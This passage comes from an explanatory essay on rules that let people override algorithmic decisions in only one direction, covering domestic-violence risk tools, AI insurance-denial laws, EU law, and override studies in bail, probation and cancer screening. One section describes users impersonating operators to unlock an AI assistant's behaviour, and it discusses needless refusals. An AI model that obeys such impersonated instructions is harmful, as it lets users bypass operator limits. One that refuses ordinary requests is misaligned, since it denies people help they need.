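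His own answer is proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution and also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. To find a usable version, people first set a safety target, then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the principle consistent.

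An absolute ban on relaxing overrides does poorly on both parts where patrols are scarce. A mere possibility of harm that justifies keeping a patrol with one woman also justifies sending it to another. Requiring specific evidence of danger often removes this contradiction, because police may have such evidence about only one of the two. But the ban then has no basis in cases without that evidence. Where protection is plentiful, the ban may be consistent, but it must still be the least burdensome way to meet the safety target. Letting officers lower a level when they have documents and a colleague agrees might be less burdensome and prevent nearly as many attacks, though nobody can be certain without trying it.

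Steel also uses history to defend precaution. He compares cases in which governments ignored early warnings, often with serious and lasting harm, to cases that critics cite as excessive caution. In many of the cases critics cite, governments imposed no regulation, and in most of the others the measures were limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Steel attributes the pattern to influential parties who profit from delay. That explanation may not apply to policing, because no industry profits from leaving a woman unprotected.

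### Peterson's inconsistency theorem

Martin Peterson, also a philosopher, raised a formal objection in 2006. He proved that a minimal version of the principle contradicts three other conditions on choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out all four:

- *Precaution*: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes that are not negligibly unlikely, prefer the act for which such an outcome is sufficiently less likely.
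- *Archimedes*: if a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better nonfatal one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- *Dominance*: do not prefer an act if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world.
- *Total order*: preferences are complete, asymmetric and transitive.

Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but disputes its premises. The theorem assumes that people can list every possible outcome, but many writers think precaution matters most when people cannot do this. He also objects that Peterson's precaution condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. Suppose one method of repairing a leaking nuclear plant has one scenario that kills the repair team, with a probability of 10%, and another method has five such scenarios, with a probability of 4% each. The second method is preferable under Peterson's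 condition, although it is twice as likely to kill the team. Peterson stood by his conclusion in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), and Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection, to the Archimedean condition, matters most for override rules. Under this condition, people can trade a small change in the chance of death against changes in lesser outcomes, which many supporters of precaution deny. A ministry that works with a cost ratio of 20 to 1 has accepted such trades, so it cannot defend an absolute ban by saying that no saving could justify any additional risk to a woman's life. If a ministry rejects all such trades, it can make that argument consistently, but it must then explain why its program leaves any woman unprotected to save patrols.

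### One case under three rules

The versions of the principle lead to different treatment of the woman whose attacker, according to an officer, is now in prison abroad. The Rio version, combined with option value, supports a temporary cautious default. Police keep her protection in place while they contact the prison, and they set a deadline for a decision. If the prison confirms that the man is serving a long sentence, the officer may lower the level.

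To lower her level under the burden-of-proof version, the officer needs that confirmation in writing, with the release date, and perhaps a second officer's agreement. Raising it would require neither. Overrides that lower the level are still allowed, but they are harder to make than those that raise it for as long as the ministry is unsure how reliable the lowering overrides are.

Only the worst-case version of the precautionary principle could support keeping her protection once the confirmation is in the file. Two of Gardiner's conditions fail in her case, because an attack is no longer realistic and another woman could use the patrol. An absolute ban on lowering protection would need another justification, such as evidence that officers often accept false reassurances or that exceptions soon become routine.

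## How do laws and AI developers decide which side is safer?

For VioGén, the safer side is easy to choose because few people would weigh needless patrols as heavily as a killing. In other fields, the choice depends on whose losses the rule-makers count. A health insurer loses money if it pays for a needless treatment, but the patient may lose their health if it refuses a necessary one. Legislators who think mainly of the patient's loss will treat approval as the safer side.

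### Health insurance in California

Many American insurers pay for certain treatments only if the doctor has asked for approval in advance, a process called prior authorization. The insurer then decides whether the treatment is medically necessary, increasingly with the help of software. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in effect since January 2025, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do that, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

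The bill is less clear about whether software may approve care without a clinician, but it probably allows this by implication. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician, which could include approvals. However, the rest of the section lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests and requires a clinician only for denials and modifications. DMHC's *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans (2024 Legislative Session)* (2024), a letter from the Department of Managed Health Care to the insurers it regulates, also applies the "medical necessity" sentence only to denials, delays and modifications.

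According to Josh Becker, the state senator behind the bill, American insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them (West Hawaii Today, *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*, 2025). If appeals stayed that rare, an insurer could refuse every $10,000 claim, pay only the patients who appealed, and spend an average of less than $20 per claim. Regulators, lawsuits and departing customers would stop it from going that far, but insurers still have much less financial reason to avoid wrongful refusals than wrongful approvals. Requiring a clinician for refusals partly corrects for this.

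Under VioGén, Spanish officers may not lower a risk level, but California's rule lets a clinician refuse a request that the software would have approved. The California law restricts what the software can do alone, and the insurer's procedure determines which decisions a clinician can change. If the software's approvals take effect at once and only its proposed refusals go to a clinician, the clinician can change decisions only toward approval, as under a one-way rule. A clinician who sees every request can change decisions in both directions.

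### Other states

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) is more explicit. It lets algorithms approve requests but not deny care for lack of medical necessity without human review. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists four states that passed laws against AI denials in 2025, and Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* counts seven more laws in 2026. The table compares six of these laws, drawing on National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) for the four most recent.

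| State | Date | Rule on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Passed in 2025 | The medical director must review each denial individually, using independent medical judgment |
| Nebraska | Passed in 2025 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Washington | In force since 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may deny a request for lack of medical necessity |
| Iowa | In force since 1 July 2026 | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request |
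| Georgia | From 1 January 2027 | A human reviewer must assess the case, with a clinician taking part, before AI may issue a refusal |
| Utah | From 1 January 2027 | The person who refuses must use independent medical judgment |

According to Holland & Knight (2026), the 2026 laws share the principle that insurers may use AI to assist them but not as the sole basis for denying care. "Sole basis" is a low standard, since a clinician may meet it by glancing at the software's recommendation and agreeing. Arizona and Utah require more: their reviewers may not rely solely on a recommendation from any source, human or machine. But a regulator who sees only a signed refusal cannot easily tell how independent the reviewer's judgment was.

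These laws also leave out many patients, because states cannot regulate self-insured plans, in which an employer pays its workers' medical claims itself. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz said in an article carried by InsuranceNewsNet that it was unclear how much effect the state laws would have.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, has a similar rule but a different purpose. Since January 2026, its pilot programme WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has paid private companies to review requests for more than a dozen procedures in six states, with the help of AI. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a human clinician to review every refusal, or "non-affirmation", according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. Its stated aim is to give "auto-approvals" wherever possible.

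CMS created WISeR to prevent needless treatment. The agency chose services with a history of fraud or overuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis, and argues that unnecessary procedures expose patients to pain, bleeding and infection. Refusal is the safer decision for a patient who would not benefit from knee surgery, so by that reasoning a clinician should check the approvals.

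The way CMS pays the companies helps explain why it requires a check on refusals instead. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn a share of the savings when it refuses a request, unless the refusal is overturned on resubmission or appeal. It earns nothing comparable for an approval. CMS therefore needs to guard against needless refusals, even though the programme is meant to reduce needless care. It limits each company to one payment per patient for each service, audits decisions and cuts payments for inaccuracy. The audits matter because the clinician who reviews a refusal works for the company that can profit from it.

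Automatic approval applies only to requests made in advance. If a doctor treats the patient first and then sends the bill, a clinician reviews the claim whether it is approved or denied. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), companies also dismiss requests with an invalid Medicare number or missing billing details without a clinician considering whether the patient needs the treatment. The doctor can usually correct the error and apply again.

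The rule also doesn't help a patient whose request nobody answers. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, a Newsweek report by Hanson, describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in early 2026. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. In an April survey about the programme, 16 hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to receive within about two weeks.

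Cohen and Guariglia (2026) write in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* that earlier records from the programme included reports of harm to patients. Hanson notes that the warning letters themselves do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. California separately limits delay by giving insurers five business days to decide on most requests and 72 hours on urgent ones.

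### European law

Insurance laws can favour one side because they cover one kind of decision. The European Union's AI Act covers many, including hiring, credit, policing and medical devices, and no single side is safer in all of them. Article 14 therefore lets the people who oversee high-risk systems correct them in either direction. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system in a particular case, or stop it. A bank employee could overrule the system either to grant a loan or to refuse one.

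The article makes an exception for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but a decision not to act needs no confirmation. The legislators treated leaving a person alone as the safer side. They also let EU or national law drop the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. In those fields a missed match can also cause harm, for example if a dangerous suspect goes free.

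These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

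This right formally covers favourable decisions too, but people who receive a loan have no reason to contest the decision, so human review mostly gives refused applicants a second chance. The EU's separate data protection directive for police and criminal courts is more explicitly one-sided because it refers to "adverse" legal effects.

In a December 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if lenders draw strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. A lender therefore cannot avoid the article simply by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

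The European Commission has proposed loosening the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text negotiated by member states in the Council appeared to have dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) was still a draft in late May. The AI Omnibus, a separate law, did not settle the matter.

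### Requests to AI assistants

An AI assistant such as Anthropic's Claude receives instructions from both the user and the business that runs the product, which Anthropic calls the operator, and it often cannot check who wrote a message. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to scrutinise requests that unlock behaviour more than requests that it be more careful.

Suppose an operator has allowed Claude to swear, and a user's message contains a note, supposedly from the operator, telling it not to. Claude can follow the note without knowing who wrote it, because it would stop swearing if the user asked. If the operator had instead banned swearing and the note allowed it, Claude would have to consider who wrote the note, because a user may not have the authority to lift the ban.

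The break-even formula shows how much depends on the cost of being deceived. Let b be the benefit of following a genuine instruction, h the harm of following a fake one, and q the probability that the instruction is genuine. Following it is worthwhile when

q > h / (b + h)

Suppose the benefit of obeying a genuine request, b, is 1. If obeying a fake request for caution does 0.1 units of harm, the assistant should comply whenever the request has more than a 9.1% chance of being genuine. If obeying a fake request to unlock dangerous information does 20 units of harm, that chance must be above 95.2%.

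The argument works only if caution does little harm or the harm falls on the person who asked for it. A false instruction to stop discussing drug doses could do serious harm if the user is a nurse with a patient to treat. Anthropic also limits how far a genuine operator can restrict Claude. By default, Claude should still tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

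OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, has a similar effect because it ranks sources of authority. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI's rules come first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product, then those from the user. Quoted text, attached files and web search results have no authority by default. A user can usually ask for more caution on their own authority, but cannot remove a developer's restriction by pretending to be the developer.

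OpenAI does not demand proof for every request that carries some risk, though. In an example from the first Model Spec, published in May 2024, a user who claims to own a shop asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should answer, even though the claim may be false, because a refusal would fail honest shopkeepers and barely hinder a thief. OpenAI is stricter about age. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would treat users as under 18 when their age was uncertain. Adults wrongly treated as minors would face restrictions until they proved their age.

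Needless refusals can deny people medical, legal or technical help that they had good reason to seek. Anthropic's constitution describes the risks of too much caution as just as real as the risks of doing harm. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best response for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the answer to harm others. Refusing at one in a thousand makes sense only if the harm that one person would do outweighs the loss to the other 999, and for most everyday questions the harm is much smaller than the loss.

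### Green's objection

All these rules assume that human review improves the decisions it covers. Green (2022) disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 policy documents from around the world. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what such policies ask. The policies make matters worse, because officials can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame front-line staff.

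In California, for example, an insurer that refuses to cover treatment must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This helps the doctor challenge the decision, but it also makes one clinician answerable for a refusal that software may have recommended and the insurer may have left little time to review.

The best reply is that a one-way check demands less of people than Green supposes. If clinicians see only the refusals that the software proposes, careful review removes some wrongful refusals and even careless review adds none, for the same reason that protective overrides cannot push the dangerous error above a fixed limit.

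That reply compares the check with software acting alone. Green objects that the authorities might not have allowed the software at all without the promise of human review. This objection is weaker in California, where insurers were using such tools before the legislature acted. A November 2023 lawsuit had already accused UnitedHealthcare of using AI to deny claims. The objection is stronger against WISeR, because CMS introduced the AI reviews and the human check together, in a part of Medicare that had required advance approval for only a few services.

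Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must justify that use in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain public approval. He would not abolish human review or ban government algorithms. California already has some similar requirements for insurers, who must file their review procedures, including disclosures about the software, with the regulator for approval. The regulator may also inspect the tools. But California's bill does not require evidence that clinicians catch wrongful refusals. Washington will require insurers to report what share of their denials were made with the help of AI. Those reports will show how widely insurers use AI, but not how often a clinician disagreed with it.

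## How accurate are human overrides in each direction?

To choose an override rule, a ministry needs evidence on overrides in both directions. Officers using VioGén can only raise risk levels, so the evidence has to come from other fields, such as probation, bail and child welfare, where staff can usually override the algorithm in either direction. Most researchers in these fields asked whether overrides as a whole improved prediction, but a few published enough detail to check each direction separately.

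### Probation officers mostly raise risk levels

The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), analysed 259,571 people on federal probation or supervised release in the United States. Officers had scored them with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) between 2012 and 2017. The PCRA adds up points for 15 risk factors and assigns one of four levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. Officers supervise people at higher levels more closely. Officers could raise or lower a level with a supervisor's approval. The researchers checked who was arrested again within 24 months.

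Officers overrode the level in 10.6% of cases, and about 99% of these overrides raised it. They made nearly half of the overrides under a policy for people convicted of sex offences, which placed 93% of these people at the highest level. Most of the rest were discretionary, and officers had to justify each one in writing.

Canadian studies of similar tools show the same tendency, except in Québec. The figures in the last two rows come from Cohen and colleagues' review of earlier work.

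| Group | People assessed | Share overridden | Share of overrides that raised the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal supervision | 259,571 | 10.6% | about 99% |
| Ontario, adults | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94.1% |
| Canada, young offenders | 388 | 59% | 100% |
| Québec, adults | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% |

In all four groups, the risk levels after overrides predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Guay and Parent's 2018 study looks like the best source on relaxing overrides, because the Québec officers it covers lowered 144 levels and raised 93. But the drop in accuracy that Cohen and colleagues cite from it combines both directions, so it does not show which overrides reduced accuracy.

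A formal ban on lowering levels would change little where officers rarely lower them anyway. In the US data, it would have affected about 250 people. Officers may avoid lowering levels because they expect more blame for a new crime than for needless supervision.

### Why the usual accuracy measure is misleading

Most of these studies measure the accuracy of overrides by the area under the curve (AUC), which VioGén's developers also used. Here, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half. Among people whose levels officers changed, the AUC fell from 0.67 for the original levels to 0.56 for the adjusted ones. It fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for discretionary overrides alone, and from 0.66 to 0.51 for overrides under the sex-offence policy.

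That last fall in AUC was almost automatic, because AUC measures how well the levels rank people and the policy put nearly everyone at the same level. The AUC would have fallen about as far if these people had been twice as dangerous.

The AUC can also fall when overrides reduce the total harm from errors. For a yes-or-no rating, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it weights them equally, however harmful each kind of error is and however rare the danger is. In the example of 10,000 women, the program alone has an AUC of 0.85. Protective overrides lower it to 0.83, but if a missed danger counts as 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, they also cut the total harm from 4,900 to 3,720.

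A one-way rule calls for the two-condition test instead, which compares the rate of harm after overrides in each direction with the break-even probability.

### Applying the test to probation

Cohen and colleagues report new arrests by original level, as this test requires. They also matched most of the people who had an override with others who had similar scores, ages and backgrounds but no override. The third column of the table gives arrest rates for the matched group, estimated from the published regression.

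| Level the PCRA assigned | New arrests, level overridden | New arrests, no override | Cost ratio above which raising the level pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | about 6% | 13.3 to 1 |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | about 18% | 4.3 to 1 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | about 29% | 2.6 to 1 |

The second and third columns are nearly the same, so an officer's decision to raise a level did little to predict who would be arrested again. A 2016 study of 58,524 federal assessments found the same thing.

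Whether these overrides pass the test therefore depends almost entirely on how much worse it is to miss a new arrest than to supervise someone needlessly. If it is 20 times worse, the break-even probability is 4.8%. All three groups are above that, but so are the low-risk people whom officers left alone, about 6% of whom had a new arrest. An agency that accepted the 20-to-1 ratio should supervise all low-risk people more closely, not just the ones officers picked.

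The officers' written reasons suggest why their overrides added so little. More than half of the reasons were factors the PCRA already counts, such as drug use or a criminal record, so the overrides counted them twice. Officers also raised some levels for reasons other than predicted risk, such as a court order for electronic monitoring, which meant more work for them.

The outcome is also crude, because a new arrest could be for anything from a misdemeanour to murder. Officers who raise the level of someone convicted of a sex offence are presumably worried about another sex offence, and these arrest rates do not show how well they predicted that.

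The few relaxing overrides were more accurate. Overrides moved 175 people to the low level, most of them from low/moderate. Of these, 9.7% had a new arrest, compared with about 18% of similar people who stayed at low/moderate. That is only 17 people, so the true rate could be from about 6% to 15%, but that whole range is below 18%. The officers seem to have picked out people who were safer.

This is evidence against a rule that allows only protective overrides, but it does not refute one. At an arrest rate of 9.7%, lowering the level is the better choice if a missed arrest is less than 9.3 times as bad as needless supervision. If a missed arrest is 20 times as bad, it would still be right to ban lowering. The officers had also chosen these few cases carefully and obtained a supervisor's approval, so they might do worse if they lowered levels routinely.

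### When supervision changes the outcome

All of these arrest rates were measured after officers had acted. If closer supervision prevented some crimes, the people whose levels officers raised were more dangerous than their arrest rates suggest.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that supervision explains the low rates, because 15.0% of the overridden group had a new arrest whether they are grouped by original or adjusted level. But both totals count the same people and the same arrests, so they would match whether or not supervision had reduced arrests.

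The next table shows how much this matters for the people officers moved up from the low level. Of these people, 7.0% had a new arrest. The table assumes that closer supervision costs the same whether or not a person needs it.

| Share of new arrests that closer supervision prevents | Arrest rate without it | Arrests prevented per 100 people | Cost ratio above which raising the level pays |
|---|---|---|---|
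| 10% | 7.8% | 0.8 | 129 to 1 |
| 50% | 14.0% | 7.0 | 14 to 1 |
| 80% | 35.0% | 28.0 | 3.6 to 1 |

The same 7.0% could therefore result from a nearly useless override or a very valuable one. Closer supervision might also raise the arrest rate by uncovering crimes that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. For the 175 people at the low level, the 9.7% includes any arrests that lighter supervision failed to prevent.

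*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this problem. It examines a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers used algorithmic alerts to help students at risk of dropping out. Of the 20 kinds of help that advisers could record, five were related to students' later results even after accounting for information available to an algorithm. The advisers' notes mention things like money troubles and career plans, which may explain why. But the help itself may have changed the results, and the paper shows that observational data alone cannot establish that experts directed it to the right people. An agency could find out whether its officers choose the right cases by letting a random half of their proposed overrides take effect and comparing the two halves.

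### Bail judges

In bail decisions, the protective override is to detain the defendant, so the judge never learns whether that person would have committed misconduct if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a way to estimate this, using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm recommended release or detention. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

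A rota decided which judge heard which case, so the judges faced similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there would be if judges detained nobody. They repeated this for people below various risk scores to work out how the algorithm would have done at each judge's release rate.

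About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than random release would have, with a standard error of 14 points.

These results compare whole sets of decisions, so they do not show whether the harsh or the lenient overrides were at fault. The published tables allow a rough check of the lenient ones. Judges released 54% of the people whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and 29% of those released later committed misconduct. These overrides were worthwhile if one case of misconduct is less than 2.4 times as bad as one needless detention.

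In the other direction, judges detained 12% of the people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 13.8% of everyone recommended for release would have committed misconduct if released. Among those whom judges did release, about 14% committed misconduct. These figures imply that about 12% of the people detained against the recommendation would have done so, so there is no sign that judges were picking out the more dangerous defendants. But sampling error in the 13.8% alone would allow any rate from zero to about 26% for the detained group.

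Detention also costs far more than a month of needless patrols. The study's annual totals imply a cost of about $9,300 for each case of misconduct and about $30,000 in lost earnings and benefits for each person detained. If those averages hold for high-risk defendants, releasing someone with a 29% chance of misconduct has an expected cost of about $2,700, far less than detaining them. The researchers deliberately used the lowest available cost for each type of crime, but the average cost of misconduct would have to exceed $100,000 to reverse the result. A rule that let judges override only toward detention would have forbidden these cheaper decisions to release defendants.

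Some harsh overrides were probably reactions to other people's crimes. After judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they became 5.2 percentage points more likely to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Misconduct among the people they released did not detectably fall, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of a few points.

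The best 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and they overrode it about as often as the other judges did. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, and less to race. This suggests that who makes the override can matter as much as its direction. But Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

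### Ambulance dispatch

London's ambulance dispatchers follow a scripted protocol that recommends how urgently to respond to each call, and they can upgrade the recommendation. A 2007 study compared a year of upgraded calls with calls that stayed at the recommended level. It counted a call as serious if paramedics took the patient to hospital with blue lights on.

There was no clear evidence that upgraded calls were more likely to be serious. For upgrades from the level called Charlie to the next one, Delta, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 2.33. If 10% of the calls left at Charlie were serious, that interval would mean that between about 4% and 21% of the upgraded calls were serious. Upgrading would then be worthwhile only if missing a serious call were at least 26 times as bad as a needless upgrade at the low end of that range, or about 4 times as bad at the high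 end. The results for cardiac arrest are even less informative, with an interval from 0 to 41.

The study concluded that the protocol is more accurate than dispatchers' own judgment, but the data are too weak to support that. The researchers also had ties to the protocol's maker.

### Child-welfare call workers

The most encouraging evidence for protective overrides comes from a software fault in a child-welfare tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The tool scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. After its launch in August 2016, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers saw some scores that were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculates the correct scores and compares them with the workers' decisions.

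When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, workers sent almost 60% of the calls for investigation, about twice the share for other calls with the same displayed scores. The agency opened a case after more than half of these investigations, compared with 15% for the other calls, which suggests that the workers were often right to investigate. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a follow-up study, also found that workers were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low.

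Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Below the top of the scale, they investigated calls with overestimated scores about as often as correctly scored ones. At the top, the county had nearly a one-way rule, because workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call the tool had marked for mandatory investigation. They still dropped 34% of these calls, and 43% of those the tool had marked by mistake.

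This pattern would suit a protective-only rule, but the study measures errors against the corrected score, which is only a prediction. Part of the pattern would appear even if workers had mostly ignored the score, because the underestimated calls involved families with more worrying records. Workers could also look up those records themselves, so they had better data than the tool on these calls. VioGén's officers don't have this advantage when they made the mistakes on the form themselves.

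People who can see the underlying data may still miss an AI's errors. In one experiment, 462 nursing students and nurses saw patients' vital signs and test results along with an AI's prediction of an emergency. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved their judgments by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate predictions made them more than 100% worse. Unlike the call workers, the participants assessed simulated cases.

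Nobody can apply the full test to Allegheny's data, because the study does not report what happened to children whose calls workers dropped. Hospital records could help, because an injury can appear in them whether or not anyone investigated the family. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used such records from Colorado in a randomised trial that gave child-protection workers an algorithm's advice.

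### Sales forecasts

Companies that forecast demand for their products have the most detailed records of human adjustments in both directions, and they can check each forecast against actual sales. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies, where staff could adjust a statistical forecast up or down.

At the three non-retail companies, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the reduction would have been more than 20 points. Over a third of the upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, meaning sales came in below the original forecast. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism about promotions and price cuts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, a fuller analysis of data from four supply-chain companies,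 likewise found that upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

If running out of stock is worse than having too much, raising the forecast is the safer change. A protective-only rule would then have kept the bad adjustments and banned the good ones. Police officers have no product to promote, so the same bias may not affect them, but the example shows that people's judgment can be worst in the direction a rule allows.

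Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured error. A forecast can be 300% too high but never more than 100% too low, so average percentage error gives more weight to overshooting. Upward adjustments at the same three companies were also larger, averaging 57.5% of the original forecast, compared with 21.7% for downward ones (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*). But downward adjustments also did better on median error, which extreme cases barely affect.

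The fourth company, a retailer, had the worst results. Its staff's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. When the researchers asked why, they learned that the staff's "forecasts" were often stock levels high enough to cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predictions of sales. Setting stock this way can be sensible, but percentage error can't show whether it was. To judge the adjustments, the company would have had to compare the cost of empty shelves with the cost of unsold goods. It had never done so, nor had it checked whether the adjustments left it with too much stock or too little.

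## What have one-way checks done in breast cancer screening?

Breast cancer screening gives clearer evidence on one-way checks than most of the fields above, because follow-up tests show which of the women called back have cancer. Clinics have had radiologists check images that an AI classified as normal, and have also had an AI check images that radiologists judged normal. Calling the woman back is the safer side here because the dangerous error is a missed cancer. The opposite error is a needless recall, which can bring worry, extra scans and sometimes a biopsy.

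Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied both roles at once in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

### Two checks in one programme

Germany uses double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. The conference can dismiss the case, as it did with almost two-thirds of cases in PRAIM. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan.

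Radiologists could choose to read images in software that included an AI called Vara MG. For 260,739 women, at least one of the two radiologists did so. The AI tagged 59% of their examinations "normal", but radiologists still read them and could send any of them to the conference. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software could show an alert, but only after the radiologist had recorded the examination as unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The remaining examinations (about 39%) had neither a tag nor an alert.

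| | Radiologists checking "normal" tags | AI alerts checking radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations checked | 154,891 tagged normal | 2,233 alerts shown |
| Result of the check | 8,032 sent to conference | 1,077 alerts accepted |
| Recalls | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers | 20 | 204 |
| Cancers per recall | 1.0% | 37.7% |
| Needless recalls per cancer | 94 | 1.7 |

These figures do not show that the AI is a better checker than a radiologist, because the two checked very different groups of women. The AI's makers had set the "normal" tag to cover the least suspicious 60% or so of examinations, where even an excellent radiologist would find few cancers. The alerts covered only the examinations that the AI rated most suspicious. Radiologists found the group's other 1,455 cancers, 87% of the total, without overruling a "normal" tag or accepting an alert.

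Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers found after alerts would otherwise have been missed. That number may be too high, because an alert follows one radiologist's reading, and the other radiologist could have sent some of these women to the conference anyway.

### A fairer comparison

A smaller German study allows a more direct comparison. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists and an AI called Transpara independently assessed the mammograms of 15,356 women. Any of the three could send a case to the conference. We can work out what happened when only the radiologists or only the AI flagged a case by subtracting the published totals.

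| Who found the case suspicious | Sent to conference | Recalls | Cancers | Cancers per recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 275 | 92 | 33.5% |
| Radiologists only | 1,041 | 414 | 13 | 3.1% |
| AI only | 861 | 149 | 10 | 6.7% |

The two-condition test applies to these disagreements. Recalling the women whom only the AI found suspicious is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than about 14 times as bad as a needless recall. For the women whom only radiologists found suspicious, the threshold is about 31 times. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is bad enough to pass the higher threshold should recall both groups, which means acting whenever either the AI or the radiologists find something suspicious.

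The gap between 3.1% and 6.7% could be chance, since it is based on 23 cancers. The conference also saw the AI's results before deciding whom to recall. But the radiologists' check was clearly more useful here than PRAIM's figures for normal-tagged images suggest. It covered every examination below the AI's top risk score, including many that were moderately suspicious. Four of the 13 cancers the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

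### What if nobody read the normal-tagged images?

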